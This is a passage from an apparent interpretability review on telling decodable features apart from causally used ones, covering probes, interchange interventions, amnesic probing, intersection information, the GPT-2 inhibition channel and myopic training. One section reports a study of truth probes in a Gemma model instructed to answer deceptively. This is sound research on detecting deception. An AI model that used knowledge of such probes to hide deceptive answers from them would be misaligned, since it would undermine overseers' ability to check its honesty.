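Guo and colleagues also found the opposite mismatch when they selected features by a statistical importance score. For 37% of these pairs in GPT-2, about 30% in the Gemma models and 4% in Llama, the probe predicted almost no change from removing the feature, although the gradient estimate was above their threshold. In nearly all these cases, the feature was never active at the final position, the only one the probe read, while the intervention also removed the feature at earlier positions. These cases look like listening without signaling only because the two tests covered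 different positions.

The feature with the highest importance score doesn't always affect the output most. For example, given "In Turkey, people commonly speak", Gemma-2-9B assigned "Turkish" a probability of 0.349. Removing the feature with the highest importance score changed this to 0.353, while removing the feature ranked 23rd changed it to 0.403. Guo and colleagues picked this example after the main analysis, using a rule that required their own selection method to do better, so it isn't evidence of how common such cases are.

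They recommend estimating an intervention's effect from gradients, which requires only one backward pass per prompt. When removing a single feature had any effect, the gradient predicted the effect's direction in 91 to 97% of cases, compared with 17 to 35% for the probe. Part of the difference comes from the scoring rule, which counted a prediction of no change as wrong.

### A truth probe and its features

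Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026), in *Decodability is Not Causality*, studied a probe that distinguishes true from false statements in layer 20 of Gemma-2-9B-Instruct. They instructed the model to answer deceptively when labeling statements as true or false. They then ranked the layer's 16,384 features once by how closely each feature's direction $d_i$ aligns with the probe's direction $w$, measured as $|w^\top d_i|$, and once by how sensitive the model's preference for "True" over "False" is to each feature. Only 12 features were in the top 100 of both rankings, though chance would produce fewer than one.

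They then removed sets of 16 features and recorded how often the model's answer changed and how much the probe's reading shifted:

| Features removed | Answers changed | Relative shift in the probe's reading |
|---|---|---|
| Chosen by alignment and activation | 17.6% | 0.399 |
| High in both rankings | 12.1% | 0.049 |
| Most aligned with the probe | 6.1% | 0.164 |
| Highest sensitivity | 5.4% | 0.055 |
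| Random | 0.8% | 0.002 |

With 54 features that ranked high for both the probe and sensitivity, the share of changed answers rose to 27%. Features that ranked high only for the probe changed about 6% of answers, even though they shifted the probe's reading more.

Removing the probe's whole direction changed 18.1% of answers, so the direction affected behavior and wasn't just a by-product. The mismatch came from judging features by alignment alone, which ignores how active they are. A feature with an alignment of 0.9 and an activation of 0.1 contributes 0.09 to the probe's reading, while one with an alignment of 0.3 and an activation of 5 contributes 1.5. When Tiwari and colleagues took activation into account, 16 features changed almost as many answers as the whole direction. The same set also shifted the probe's reading the most, so the features that drove the probe were largely the ones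 that affected the answer.

An effect on truth judgments is also different from an effect on honesty. In a test with 800 statements, removing 16 features that ranked high on both lists changed 86 answers from "True" to "False" and 4 in the other direction. Accuracy fell from 40% to 33%. The features may support the answer "True" whether or not it is correct. All these results come from one model, one layer and one task, so it is unclear how general they are.

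### Features whose effects depend on context

A feature can also affect the output strongly but differently in each context. Hoang, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions*, removed the same feature in many contexts and recorded how the scores of all tokens in the vocabulary changed. They worked with Gemma-2-2B and three types of sparse autoencoder. If $v_i$ is the direction of the change in context $i$, scaled to length 1, they measure agreement across $n$ contexts as

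$$C = \frac{1}{n(n-1)} \sum_{i \neq k} v_i^\top v_k.$$

Suppose that removing a feature lowers only the score of "apple" in two contexts and only the score of "chair" in two others. The effects point in the same direction in two of the six pairs of contexts and are at right angles in the other four, so $C$ is 1/3. The feature affects the output in every context, but not in a consistent direction.

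Few features had effects in one consistent direction. Hoang and colleagues distinguish "value-like" features, associated with facts such as a city's country, from "pointer-like" features, associated with operations such as copying a word from the prompt. Pointer-like features mostly had scattered effects. Value-like features more often had structured effects, but these usually spanned several directions.

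Features were selected as pointer-like if they were active at the final position in at least 90% of a task's examples. Removing all the selected features at once reduced accuracy in every combination of task and autoencoder. The reduction was largest in a task that required applying rules about made-up words, where removing 20 features cut accuracy from 100% to 17.9%. Removing 20 control features with similar activity left it at 92.1% on average. The reduction was smallest in a copying task, where removing five features left accuracy at 95.7%, compared with 98.3% for the controls.

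The model clearly depends on these features, but the way Hoang and colleagues selected them limits what their activity can signal. If a feature is active in nearly every example of a task, its being active can't indicate which answer is right. The feature might instead indicate the type of task, carry more specific information in its strength, or act as a constant that later layers rely on. Setting the features to zero can't distinguish these possibilities. Replacing their activations with those from another example of the same task would test whether the model responds to differences within the task, and using an example from a different task would test whether it responds to the type of task.

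### Effects on the answer, not on a receiver

All five groups found that evidence about what activates a feature or what a probe can decode is a poor guide to what an intervention will do. But their measurements differ considerably:

| Study | What stands in for signaling | Intervention | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Huang and Chang | Accuracy of a probe for the count | Copying a token's activation | The predicted count |
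| Arad and colleagues | Match between activating and favored tokens | Greatly amplifying a feature | Probabilities of the favored tokens |
| Guo and colleagues | Slope across prompts | Small steps along a feature's direction | Log-probability of the right answer |
| Tiwari and colleagues | Alignment with a probe | Removing a set of features | "True" or "False" |
| Hoang and colleagues | Activity in most examples of a task | Removing features | Scores of all tokens, or accuracy |

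The size of the intervention alone can change the result. In their main comparison, Guo and colleagues moved activations by steps so small that the probability of the right answer typically changed by less than a tenth of a percent. When they moved activations by five times a feature's largest natural activation, the gradient estimate was off by more than half for most of the features they had chosen by importance score. A feature with almost no effect in one study might therefore have a large effect under another study's intervention.

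None of these experiments measured how a particular later component responded, so they test listening only in a broad sense. They don't isolate a particular sender either, because the experimenters changed a token's whole activation or features of the whole residual stream.

A researcher could run a more specific test on the counting model. They would choose a middle-layer head that attends from CLS to the object tokens, and replace one object token's activation only where that head computes its values. If the head's output to CLS changes, the head is listening to that token. To identify the sender as well, they would replace only the part of that activation written by one earlier component.

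## Checking that the receiver uses what the signal carries

Even if head 3.0 passes both tests, head 7.9 may be responding to something other than repetition in 3.0's output.

An example with two bits makes the problem clear. Suppose that a sender's write has two coordinates, P and Q, each independently 1 or −1 with equal probability. The receiver reads only the second coordinate and outputs Q. A researcher who is interested in P trains a probe on the write and predicts P perfectly, so the signaling test is positive, at 1 bit. The researcher then replaces the write with one from a random other text. This changes the receiver's output half the time, so the listening test is positive too, and the CIC is as high as it can be for a receiver with two responses. The mistake becomes visible only when the researcher sorts the swaps by what they changed:

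| What differs between the two writes | Share of random swaps | Does the receiver's output change? |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 25% | No |
| Only P | 25% | No |
| Only Q | 25% | Yes |
| Both | 25% | Yes |

Properties of real text are rarely independent, which makes the mistake harder to notice. Suppose P and Q agree in 90% of texts. A swap that changes P then also changes Q with probability $0.9 \times 0.9 + 0.1 \times 0.1 = 0.82$, while a swap that leaves P alone changes Q with probability only 0.18. The receiver seems to follow P closely, although it still doesn't read P.

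### Swaps that change one property

The most direct remedy is to use only matched swaps, in which the replacement comes from a text that differs in the named property and in as little else as possible. Interpretability researchers call such a swap an interchange intervention. For head 3.0, the sentence pair from the signaling test changes whether "John" is a repeat, but one pair isn't enough, because a repeated name also has an earlier position and an identity that 3.0 could pass on. The researcher needs further pairs that change those and keep the repetition:

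| Original text | Text that supplies the write | What changes | Does the claim predict a response from 7.9? |
|---|---|---|---|
| John and Mary … John | Peter and Mary … John | Whether the name is a repeat | Yes |
| John and Mary … John | Mary and John … John | Where the earlier mention is | No |
| John and Mary … John | Peter and Mary … Peter | Which name is repeated | No |

If head 7.9 responds as strongly to the swap in the second row as to the swap in the first, the description "3.0 tells 7.9 that the name is a repeat" is at best incomplete.

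Causal abstraction is the formal theory behind such tests. The researcher writes the hypothesis as a small algorithm and assigns each of its variables to a part of the network. Here, one variable records whether the name is a repeat and is assigned to 3.0's write. For every pair of texts, the researcher makes the same swap in both the algorithm and the network. If the algorithm predicts the network's response for all pairs, it is a correct abstraction of that part of the network, at least for those texts. The interchange accuracy is the share of pairs for which the prediction is right.

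This score depends heavily on the choice of pairs. In the two-bit example, the hypothesis "the receiver outputs P" has an interchange accuracy of 50% on random pairs, the same as guessing. But if P and Q agree in 90% of texts, the same false hypothesis scores 90%. On pairs that differ only in P, with each pair used in both directions, it scores 50% again, and none of the changes it predicts occur. A high interchange accuracy is therefore convincing only if the pairs separate the named property from others that are likely to occur with it. No researcher can separate it from all of them, because changing a sentence always changes several properties at once, as with position and the word "and" in the induction heads example.

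A matched swap also doesn't show what the receiver does with the information. Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*, distinguish a component's causal relevance from its causal role, because the same intervention effect can fit several accounts of what the component does. They recommend first stating the supposed operation, then deriving which later quantities should change and which should not. For example, if head 7.9 copies what head 3.0 wrote at the second "John", the swap should change 7.9's output at "to" but not where 7.9 attends.

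### Removing the property

A researcher can also delete a property from the representation, rather than exchange one value of it for another, and observe whether the model performs worse. Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues did this in *Amnesic Probing* (2020) with BERT, an older language model trained to fill in missing words.

Their method trains a linear probe for the property and removes the direction the probe uses. For a direction $w$ of length 1, the new activation is

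$$h' = h - (w^\top h)\,w.$$

Other directions may still reveal the property, so the method trains a new probe on the result, removes its direction, and repeats this until a probe does at most one percentage point better than always guessing the most common label. Each round removes about one direction per label, so a property with many labels uses up many directions.

Elazar and colleagues applied this to the activations from which BERT predicts words. In the main experiment, BERT could see the word it had to predict, and it was right 94% of the time before any removal. For comparison, they removed the same number of random directions:

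| Property | Probe accuracy | Directions removed | Word accuracy after removal | Word accuracy after random removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical relation to another word | 76.0% | 738 | 7.1% | 12.3% |
| Part of speech, 45 labels | 89.5% | 585 | 12.3% | 56.5% |
| Part of speech, 12 labels | 92.3% | 264 | 61.9% | 89.7% |
| Type of name | 93.5% | 133 | 83.1% | 92.6% |
| Start of a phrase | 85.1% | 36 | 94.2% | 93.8% |
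| End of a phrase | 83.1% | 22 | 94.3% | 93.9% |

Phrase boundaries are the clearest case of a signal that this part of the model doesn't use. A probe detects them far more often than the 59% expected from guessing, but BERT predicts words slightly better when information about them is removed. Elazar and colleagues suggest that the model may have used them in an earlier layer. Removing the directions that encode the 12 parts of speech lowered BERT's word-prediction accuracy by 32 points, while removing random directions lowered it by 4, so BERT's predictions depend on something in the part-of-speech directions.

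The result for grammatical relations is much weaker than the drop to 7.1% suggests. Removing this property meant removing 738 of the 768 dimensions in BERT's activations, leaving only 30, and removing random directions instead lowered accuracy nearly as much. Elazar and colleagues nevertheless count the property among those that matter for word prediction. When they hid the word from BERT, as in its original training, accuracy was 4.67% whether they removed the property or random directions.

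Hiding the word also makes the result for phrase boundaries less clear-cut. Accuracy fell from 57.7% to 56.9% without the information about phrase starts and to 56.2% without the information about phrase ends, slightly more than with random removal. The model may therefore use phrase boundaries a little when it has to predict a word from context.

Elazar and colleagues also report that a property's probe accuracy was unrelated to its importance for word prediction, with a rank correlation of about 0.09. But with only six properties, they could have detected only a very strong relationship. The phrase boundaries are better evidence that probe accuracy can fail to reflect importance.

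A second control tests whether the method removed only the named property. Elazar and colleagues gave the model the correct labels back, retrained the part that predicts words, and checked whether accuracy recovered. Even without any removal, supplying the labels and retraining raised accuracy from the original 94% to about 97 to 98%, so full recovery means reaching that range. The model did so with the 12 parts of speech, at 97.3%. It reached only 92.7% with the 45 finer labels and 73.8% with grammatical relations, so in these cases the method had also deleted other information.

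The two-bit example shows how this happens. If P and Q are independent, the method deletes the first coordinate and stops, and the receiver is unaffected, which is the right result. If P and Q agree in 90% of texts, a probe can still predict P from Q with 90% accuracy after the first round, so the method deletes Q as well. The receiver then fails, and the researcher wrongly concludes that it was using P. If the researcher restores P, the receiver can recover to at most 90% accuracy, and the remaining 10% shortfall is the only sign of the error.

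Amnesic probing can also miss information that a model uses, because a nonlinear code may survive the procedure.

To use the method on a single connection, the researcher would remove the repetition directions from 3.0's output only where 7.9 reads it, then record 7.9's output. The random directions for comparison should come from the 64 dimensions in which 3.0 can write, since its output would have nothing to remove along most other directions.

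### Intersection information

Neuroscientists have the same problem, with less control over the system. Hu and colleagues cite work on human vision in which researchers could decode an object's category from many parts of the visual system, but only some of those representations predicted how people categorized the object. Intersection information measures this difference from recordings alone. It is the part of a neural response's information about a stimulus that also informs the animal's choice.

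Pica, Piasini and colleagues (2017), in *Quantifying how much sensory information in a neural code is relevant*, gave it a formal definition. Let $S$ be the stimulus, $R$ the neural response and $C$ the choice. The definition relies on shared information, written $SI(C:\{S;R\})$, which is the information about the choice that an observer could get from either the stimulus or the response. To calculate it, one considers every joint distribution $q$ that has the same relationship between $S$ and $C$, and between $R$ and $C$, as the data:

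$$SI(C:\{S;R\}) = \max_q \big[\, I_q(S;R) - I_q(S;R \mid C)\,\big].$$

Shared information isn't sufficient by itself, because a stimulus and a response can share information about a choice even if they are independent of each other. A neuron that carries no information about the stimulus could then get a positive score. Pica and colleagues therefore also calculate what the response and the choice share about the stimulus, and take the smaller value:

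$$I_{\mathrm{II}}(S;R;C) = \min\big\{\, SI(C:\{S;R\}),\; SI(S:\{R;C\}) \,\big\}.$$

Intersection information can't exceed the mutual information between any two of the three variables. In the two-bit example, let $S$ be P, $R$ be the write, and $C$ be the receiver's output, which equals Q. P and Q are independent, so $I(S;C) = 0$ and the intersection information is also zero, even though the write carries one bit about each. If the researcher chooses Q as the property $S$ instead, the intersection information is 1 bit.

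Pica and colleagues applied the measure to recordings from 299 neurons in the somatosensory cortex of rats, which had learned to tell textures apart with their whiskers. Neuroscientists had long disagreed about whether the brain uses the exact timing of a neuron's spikes or only their rate. The table gives average information per neuron, in thousandths of a bit:

| | About the texture | About the choice | Intersection |
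|---|---|---|---|
| Spike timing | 9.0 | 16.0 | 7.0 |
| Spike rate | 8.5 | 3.0 | 3.0 |

Timing and rate carried similar amounts of information about the texture, so a signaling test alone could not have favored either. Pica and colleagues estimate that about 80% of the texture information in timing also informed the choice, compared with 30% for rate.

The share of the information that informs behavior can change with learning. In *Stimulus information guides the emergence of behavior-related signals in primary somatosensory cortex*, Panniello, Gillon and colleagues (2024) recorded neurons while mice learned to report the position of a pole. The neurons carried information about the position from the start of training, but little of it informed the mice's choices. By the last stage, the share was above 75%. This figure covers only neurons with significant intersection information, a little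 over half of those recorded, so it overstates how much of the information in all the recorded neurons the mice used.

These results are still correlations. Pica and colleagues acknowledge that their measure can't distinguish a neuron that transmits the information from one whose activity merely correlates with that of neurons that do. In the two-bit example, if P and Q agree in 90% of texts, the intersection information for P rises from zero to 0.53 bits, although the receiver still ignores P. A component that the receiver never reads would score a full bit for Q if it carried a copy of Q.

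The measure also needs cases in which the choice doesn't match the stimulus. The rats were right 77% of the time, and their errors helped separate information about the texture from information about the choice. In sentences about John and Mary, GPT-2 small almost always ranks the right name above the wrong one. If the researcher treated the higher-ranked name as the choice, nearly all information about the right name would count as intersection information.

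Limited data cause further errors. Lorenz, Engel and colleagues (2025), whose software toolbox *MINT* includes the measure, warn that such an error can be as large as the true value. They recommend calculating the measure directly for at most two or three neurons, and using a decoder to compress the activity of larger groups first. A head's output would also need such compression, which can lose information.

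*Granger sensori-behavioral functional taxonomy of neuronal ensemble activity from two-photon calcium imaging* (Khosravi, Francis and colleagues, 2026) adds that the method treats each neuron in isolation and has so far covered only choices between two options. The paper's own method models a whole network and tests whether adding one variable improves the prediction of another. It has separate labels for neurons that encode the stimulus, neurons that affect behavior, and neurons that encode the part of the stimulus that informs behavior. A neuron can qualify for the first two labels without qualifying for the third, just as the sender in the two-bit example passes both tests for P. But the labels are based on prediction, so they don't establish causation either.

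Pica and colleagues suggest replacing the choice with the activity of another brain area, which would measure how much stimulus information the two areas share. A researcher could do the same with repetition as the stimulus, 3.0's write as the response and 7.9's output as the choice. In a transformer, where interventions are easy to run, the measure is most useful for screening, because it can narrow thousands of pairs of components to a few worth testing with matched swaps.

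### The inhibition signal

Merullo and colleagues tested one channel in unusual detail, the one from the inhibition heads of GPT-2 small to mover head 9.9. They applied the singular value decomposition, this time to the matrix $W_{OV}$, which determines what a head copies. Component $k$ has a strength $s_k$, reads the stream along one direction, $v_k$, and writes along another, $u_k$. At position $i$ it adds

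$$s_k \Big(\sum_j A_{ij}\, v_k^\top x_j\Big)\, u_k.$$

Since $u_k$ is fixed, the message is a single number, as it is for a neuron. A third number in the label identifies the component, so 8.10.1 is component 1 of head 8.10, counted from zero.

The experiments answer different questions:

| Step | What it tests | Where the response appears |
|---|---|---|
| Compare each component's write direction with the query and key weights of 9.9 | Whether the weights permit a channel | None; weights only |
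| Record the component's sign for both orders of the names | Signaling | None; recordings only |
| Delete the component | Listening | Attention of 9.9 |
| Set the component to chosen values in both orders | Listening and content | Attention of 9.9 |
| Do the same with other heads and components | Whether the effect is specific to the channel | Attention of 9.9 |
| Swap the component's value between matched sentences | Content | The model's answer |
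| Set several components in sentences with longer lists | Content, in a new task | Attention of 9.9 and the model's answer |

For the weights, they calculated the composition score between 9.9 and each of the 64 components of an inhibition head. In every inhibition head, one or two components stood out. The score of 8.6.2, for instance, was five standard deviations above the average for the components of head 8.6.

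**Signaling.** On sentences about John and Mary, such a component writes a number whose sign depends on whether the first or second name is the one to avoid. The sign therefore marks a position in the sentence, not a particular name. Merullo and colleagues also ran the model on ordinary web text, where the inhibition heads were active mainly in lists and other places where repetition would be wrong.

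Merullo and colleagues measured the response with an inhibition score, defined as head 9.9's attention to "Mary", the right answer, minus its attention to the first "John". The score runs from −1 to 1. Deleting the dominant component of a single inhibition head reduced the score by 7 to 14%, except for head 7.3, where it had little effect. Because they deleted the component from the weights, every later part of the model lost it, so some of the effect on head 9.9 may have been indirect.

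Another experiment measured how much of the signal these components carry together. With all components present, the average inhibition score was about 0.7. When the experimenters kept only the component with the highest composition score in each inhibition head, it was 0.3. When they kept only component 0, which has the largest singular value, it was 0.04. The selected components had far more effect than the strongest ones, but more than half of the full effect depends on the rest of the heads' outputs.

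**Content.** The deletion doesn't reveal whether 9.9 treats the signal as "avoid the repeated name" or "avoid the first name". In any one sentence, the two instructions can have the same effect. To separate them, Merullo and colleagues replaced the whole output of head 8.10 with a multiple of the direction in which 8.10.1 writes. They used 100 sentences in which the repeated name came first and 100 in which it came second. The two readings predict different results for a strongly negative value:

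| Order of the names | Prediction if the value means "avoid the repeated name" | Prediction if it means "avoid the first name" | Observed inhibition score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeated name first | Rises | Rises | Rises |
| Repeated name second | Rises | Falls | Falls |

A positive value had the opposite effect in both groups. So a given value directed head 9.9 away from the same position whether or not the name there was the repeated one. In the two-bit example's terms, repetition is P, position is Q, and head 9.9 reads Q from this component. The component is therefore better described as directing the mover head away from the name that comes first than as identifying which name is repeated.

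The controls show that not just any sufficiently large vector would have done the same. Outputs from randomly chosen heads didn't redirect 9.9 in this way, and neither did component 8.3.0. Component 8.3.0 is the more demanding control because no component of any other head has a higher composition score with 9.9. What 8.3.0 writes does change 9.9's attention, but not according to the order of the names.

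Merullo and colleagues also swapped values between sentences that differed as little as possible, which helps because scaling a vector can still produce outputs that the head never writes. Exchanging the inhibition components reduced the model's preference for the right name by 97.5% on average and reversed its answer in 35% of cases. Most answers stayed the same, which isn't surprising because a 100% reduction would only produce a tie.

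Merullo and colleagues presented this as evidence against the subspace illusion, and compared it with a baseline from Makelov and colleagues that scored −8% and 0%. The −8% is a weak baseline because it is the effect of replacing the whole output of the layer-8 MLP, where nobody expected to find the signal. A comparison with the inhibition heads' complete outputs would be more informative. However, Merullo and colleagues chose their directions from the weights instead of training them to change the answer, which makes an illusion less likely.

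### From two names to a list

If the channel marks positions, it should also be useful with more than two candidates. Merullo and colleagues tested this with a "laundry list" task. One sentence names several objects to buy, a second repeats all but one in a different order, and the model has to supply the missing object. They wrote 250 prompts for each list length from 3 to 20.

Scaling one component could direct head 9.9 only to the first or last object. The next experiment varied the dominant components of heads 7.9, 8.6 and 8.10 together, in steps of 10 from −100 to 100, for a total of 9,261 combinations. These formed one region for each position in the list, where head 9.9 attended mostly to the object at that position. With around nine or ten objects, the regions became small and started to break up.

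Setting the three components to the region for the right answer raised accuracy on lists of three from 64% to 86%. On lists of eight, accuracy reached about 51%, roughly what the unmodified model achieves on lists of four. The experimenters had to know where the right answer was to choose the region, so the gains measure how well the channel can direct copying and aren't a method for improving the model on lists.

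Merullo and colleagues suspect that the model fails on long lists partly because the regions become too small. Accuracy falls as the regions shrink, and the intervention helps less on longer lists, which is consistent with this explanation. But they didn't vary region size independently of the number of objects, so other effects of list length could contribute.

### Two other candidate channels

There is less evidence for head 3.0. Its components 3.0.1 and 3.0.2 stood out in the weights for their composition with inhibition component 7.9.6. On long sequences of random tokens, the directions of these two components separated repeated tokens from new ones fairly well. This is good evidence of signaling, because random tokens have no grammar or story that could reveal the repetition.

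For listening, Merullo and colleagues added vectors from this two-dimensional space to the stream at "Mary" or the first "John", just before the inhibition heads, and changed which name 9.9 avoided. The added vectors could affect 9.9 through any later component, and they weren't added at the second "John", where 3.0 is supposed to write its signal for 7.9. The result supports the claim that later heads respond to this kind of signal. Testing whether 3.0 signals repetition to 7.9 still requires matched swaps on that route, including the ones that change only the position of the earlier mention.

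Component 8.3.0 shows why a channel suggested by the weights needs to be tested. Its high composition score made Merullo and colleagues suspect an undiscovered channel from head 8.3 into head 9.9. Head 8.3 attends to nouns that fit a later verb. In sentences like "I saw the book. I am reading the", it gave about 35% of its attention to a fitting noun, compared with 5% to an unfitting one. They then subtracted 1,000 times the component's write direction from the residual stream. Head 9.9's attention to the token that head 8.3 had selected rose only from 9% to 12% on average, and the effect was inconsistent across examples. They suggest the interaction for further study.

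### The missing key channel and the question of larger models

Merullo and colleagues looked for a similar channel through keys, from previous-token head 4.11 to induction head 5.5, and found no component that stood out. One likely reason is that this message has to carry more information. Repetition and the order of two names each need one bit, but an induction head needs the identity of the previous token, out of a vocabulary of about 50,000, which is hard to encode in a single number. Swapping 4.11's whole write between matched prompts that differ in the previous token would test the connection without assuming that it uses only one or two directions.

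Franco and Crovella found that the singular vectors that matter to a head depend on the input, whereas Merullo and colleagues chose one or two by hand for each connection, relying mostly on the weights. A channel that uses different directions on different texts might therefore not stand out in any single component. The two groups arrived at the decomposition independently, which strengthens the evidence that inhibition heads influence mover heads through only a few directions. However, both studied the same task in GPT-2 small.

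Merullo and colleagues checked one other model of similar size, Pythia-160m. It has an inhibition head, 6.6, that affects mover head 9.5, and again a single component, 6.6.2, carries most of the signal. Adding the fully trained component to versions of the model saved earlier in training strengthened inhibition, and subtracting it weakened inhibition. They also gave the list task to models with up to 6.9 billion parameters. These models also got worse as the lists grew longer, but more slowly. That experiment tests only for the same weakness, so it can't establish that the larger models have the same channel.

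Later work has built on the decomposition without repeating these experiments on a larger model. *Beyond Components* (2025) reports that different directions within a single head, 9.6, handle different tasks, such as separating meanings and marking important entities. *Rethinking Contextualization by Reinterpreting Attention Head Channels* (2026) uses "channel" to mean the head itself, not the directions through which one head affects another. In its account, each head connects two tokens and opens when both match a pair of the head's singular vectors. ACC++ provides the closest evidence from a larger model. It found that most signals in Gemma-2 2B use a single direction, but it didn't vary those signals to establish what they mean.

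Many newer language models encode position by rotating queries and keys, and Merullo and colleagues note that this prevents a clean calculation of the composition score for both routes. A researcher would then be unable to identify the right component from the weights, but could still find the inhibition heads by path patching, record which directions of their output change with the order of the names, and repeat the scaling experiment in both orders.

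## Whether parts of one network can be senders and receivers

If head 3.0 has passed every test so far, including content-matched swaps, the researcher can say that it causally transmits information about repetition to head 7.9. It is less clear what calling this information a message would add.

One view is that calling parts of a network senders and receivers adds nothing. Biologists who study animal signals would also ask whether the signal exists because of its effect on the receiver. Some philosophers go further and require that the receiver meet certain conditions, or that a message can be wrong.

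### A causal route and nothing more

Anyone who knows what 3.0 writes on each text, and how 7.9 responds to each write in each context, can predict the result of any intervention on this connection in the trained network. Knowing why training produced the connection wouldn't improve these predictions. On this view, "message" is just a convenient name for a route that has passed the tests, and a researcher who wants to monitor or edit a model needs nothing more.

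Biologists' use of the word "communication" gives this view some support. In *Scale-Free Communication?*, Rorot (2025) analyzed more than a million articles from biology and cognitive science, and argues that the word has the same core meaning for cells, tissues and whole organisms, and that it describes a causal structure with a sender, a receiver and a signal. Cells can therefore communicate even when they belong to the same body. But the cells and organisms in these articles all have an evolutionary history, so usage in biology can't settle whether the causal structure would be enough for communication without one.

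The main objection is that the word "message" would apply to too many things. Yetman (2025), in *Representation in large language models*, cites a similar complaint by the philosopher William Ramsey, who says that researchers call almost any causal link between a network's input and output a "representation". Matched swaps largely meet this objection, because few of the many connected pairs of heads in a transformer would pass this test for a specific property.

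The history of a connection can also help predict the effects of further training, even if the finished network looks the same either way. If 3.0 writes repetition information only because 7.9 uses it, then deleting 7.9 and training the model further should weaken the signal, whereas the signal should remain if 3.0 writes it for some other reason.

### Signals and cues

In *Animal Signals* (2003), John Maynard Smith and David Harper distinguished signals from cues in animals. A signal changes the behavior of another organism, evolved because of that effect, and works because the receiver's response has evolved too. A cue can guide behavior just as well, but it didn't evolve for that purpose.

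Mosquitoes, for example, find people partly by the carbon dioxide that people exhale. This carbon dioxide would pass both tests, since it varies with whether a person is present and changes where the mosquito flies. But attracting mosquitoes is not why people exhale it, so it is a cue. In the terms used for networks, a cue is a by-product signal that some receiver has learned to use.

Philosophers have built theories of meaning on the same idea. In *Teleosemantics and Pushmi-Pullyu Representations*, Artiga sets out a standard version in which a sender and a receiver each have a function, which is an effect that explains why selection favored a trait, as pumping blood does for the heart. The sender's function is to help the receiver by producing a certain state when a certain condition holds. The receiver's function is to do something that has normally succeeded because that condition held.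 For example, when a beaver splashes the water with its tail, other beavers flee. The splash means danger because danger is what has made fleeing useful.

Sender and receiver can both be inside one animal. Artiga gives the example of the red-backed salamander, in which one mechanism detects the smell of predators such as garter snakes and another responds by reducing the search for food. The internal state that connects them counts as a representation of a predator, although neither mechanism is an organism. Some theories in this family don't require a receiver and instead derive the meaning from what the sender is supposed to detect.

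Training can play the role in networks that evolution plays in organisms. The philosopher Nicholas Shea names learning alongside natural selection as a process that stabilizes representations. So for head 3.0, the question is whether training made it write information about repetition because this improved what head 7.9 does.

### Blocking the feedback from receiver to sender

Training adjusts each weight according to its gradient, which measures how the loss would change if that weight changed. A sender gets part of its gradient through the receivers that use its output. An experimenter can block this part while still letting the receivers use the output. If the signal forms anyway, it didn't need the receivers' feedback. The scrambled channel in the matrix games was a cruder version of this test, because it removed the information as well as the feedback.

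Wu, Morris and Levine (2024), in *Do Language Models Plan Ahead for Future Tokens?*, blocked the gradient between token positions. A language model predicts the next token at every position, and each prediction has its own loss. Let $\ell_j$ be the loss at position $j$, and let $\theta_i$ stand for the model's weights as position $i$ uses them. The gradient of the total loss is then

$$\nabla_\theta L = \sum_i \nabla_{\theta_i}\ell_i + \sum_i \sum_{j>i} \nabla_{\theta_i}\ell_j.$$

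The first sum improves each position's own prediction, and the second improves later predictions by changing the activations at earlier positions. Wu and colleagues dropped the second sum and called the result myopic training. Later positions could still attend to earlier ones, and the weights that turn earlier activations into keys and values were still trained on the later losses. Training could therefore adapt receivers to any cue in the earlier activations, but it gave senders no feedback from receivers.

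The experiment separates two reasons why a model may hold information that is useful later. In "pre-caching", the model computes the information because it will be useful at later positions. In "breadcrumbs", the model computes the information for the current prediction, and it happens to be useful later too. Pre-cached information corresponds to a signal, and breadcrumbs correspond to a cue.

Wu and colleagues first built a task in which breadcrumbs would be of little help. At each position $n$, the model receives a random number $x_n$ and a switch $z_n$, which is 1 with probability $p$ and otherwise 0. It has to output

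$$y_n = z_n \sum_{i=1}^{10} \sin(10\,x_{n-i}) + (1 - z_n)\,x_n.$$

The answer is the current number if the switch is off, and a sum of sines of the previous ten numbers if it is on. The value $\sin(10\,x_n)$ is never needed at position $n$, but computing it there saves work later. The table gives the loss of two-layer transformers, divided by $p$ so that the rows are comparable. A model that always answered 0 would score 1.26.

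| Probability that the switch is on | Ordinary training | Feedback blocked |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0074 | 1.26 |
| 0.3 | 0.0030 | 1.03 |
| 0.1 | 0.016 | 0.97 |
| 0.01 | 0.096 | 1.10 |

With ordinary training, a linear probe could read $\sin(10\,x_n)$ from the activations after the first layer. The probe couldn't have computed the sine itself, because $x_n$ and $\sin(10\,x_n)$ have almost no correlation. With the feedback blocked, the models did badly, and the activity of single neurons suggested that they were trying to compute all ten sines at the position that needed them.

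In the last row, the switch probability is 0.01, so about 90% of the sines are never needed ($0.99^{10} \approx 0.90$), but the model learned to compute them anyway. A researcher who looked only at how often a later position uses such a signal could easily mistake it for a by-product, although the model learned to compute it only because later positions occasionally use it.

### Ordinary text

The result was quite different for ordinary text. Wu and colleagues trained models with GPT-2 small's architecture from scratch on sequences of 64 tokens:

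| Training | Loss |
|---|---|
| Ordinary | 3.28 |
| Feedback from later positions blocked | 3.40 |
| No access to earlier positions | 5.33 |

Access to earlier positions lowers the loss by 2.05, and 94% of this reduction (1.93) remains when the feedback is blocked. Most of what later positions gain from earlier ones is therefore available from cues.

This doesn't mean that 94% of the signals in an ordinary GPT-2 are cues, because the blocked model may have found substitutes for signals that the ordinary model uses. Wu and colleagues therefore also tested the ordinary model by training a second model that read its activations at earlier positions but was optimized only for the current prediction. The second model's loss was 3.26, just 0.02 lower than the ordinary model's, so helping later predictions makes the ordinary model's current prediction only slightly worse. However, this comparison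 misses any signal that doesn't worsen the current prediction, such as one that a head with spare capacity might write purely to help a later head.

Signals may be more important in larger models. In the Pythia family, the gap between ordinary and blocked training grew with size from 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters. But these models had already gone through ordinary training, so any signals could have formed before the experiment. The experiment shows how well the models do when the feedback stops, but not whether the signals would have formed without it.

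### Three sources of a feature

Later work found a complication that the distinction between signals and cues doesn't cover. A transformer uses the same weights at every position, so if training teaches it to compute something where it is useful, it may compute the same thing where it is useless. Rofin, Naghiyev and Hahn (2026), in *Understanding the Emergence of Seemingly Useless Features in Next-Token Predictors*, call this circuit sharing. For a feature at a given position and layer, they split the gradient into three parts:

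| Part of the gradient | How it reaches the weights |
|---|---|
| Direct | Through the activation at this position, from the next prediction |
| Pre-cached | Through the same activation, from later predictions |
| Shared | By any path that doesn't pass through this activation |

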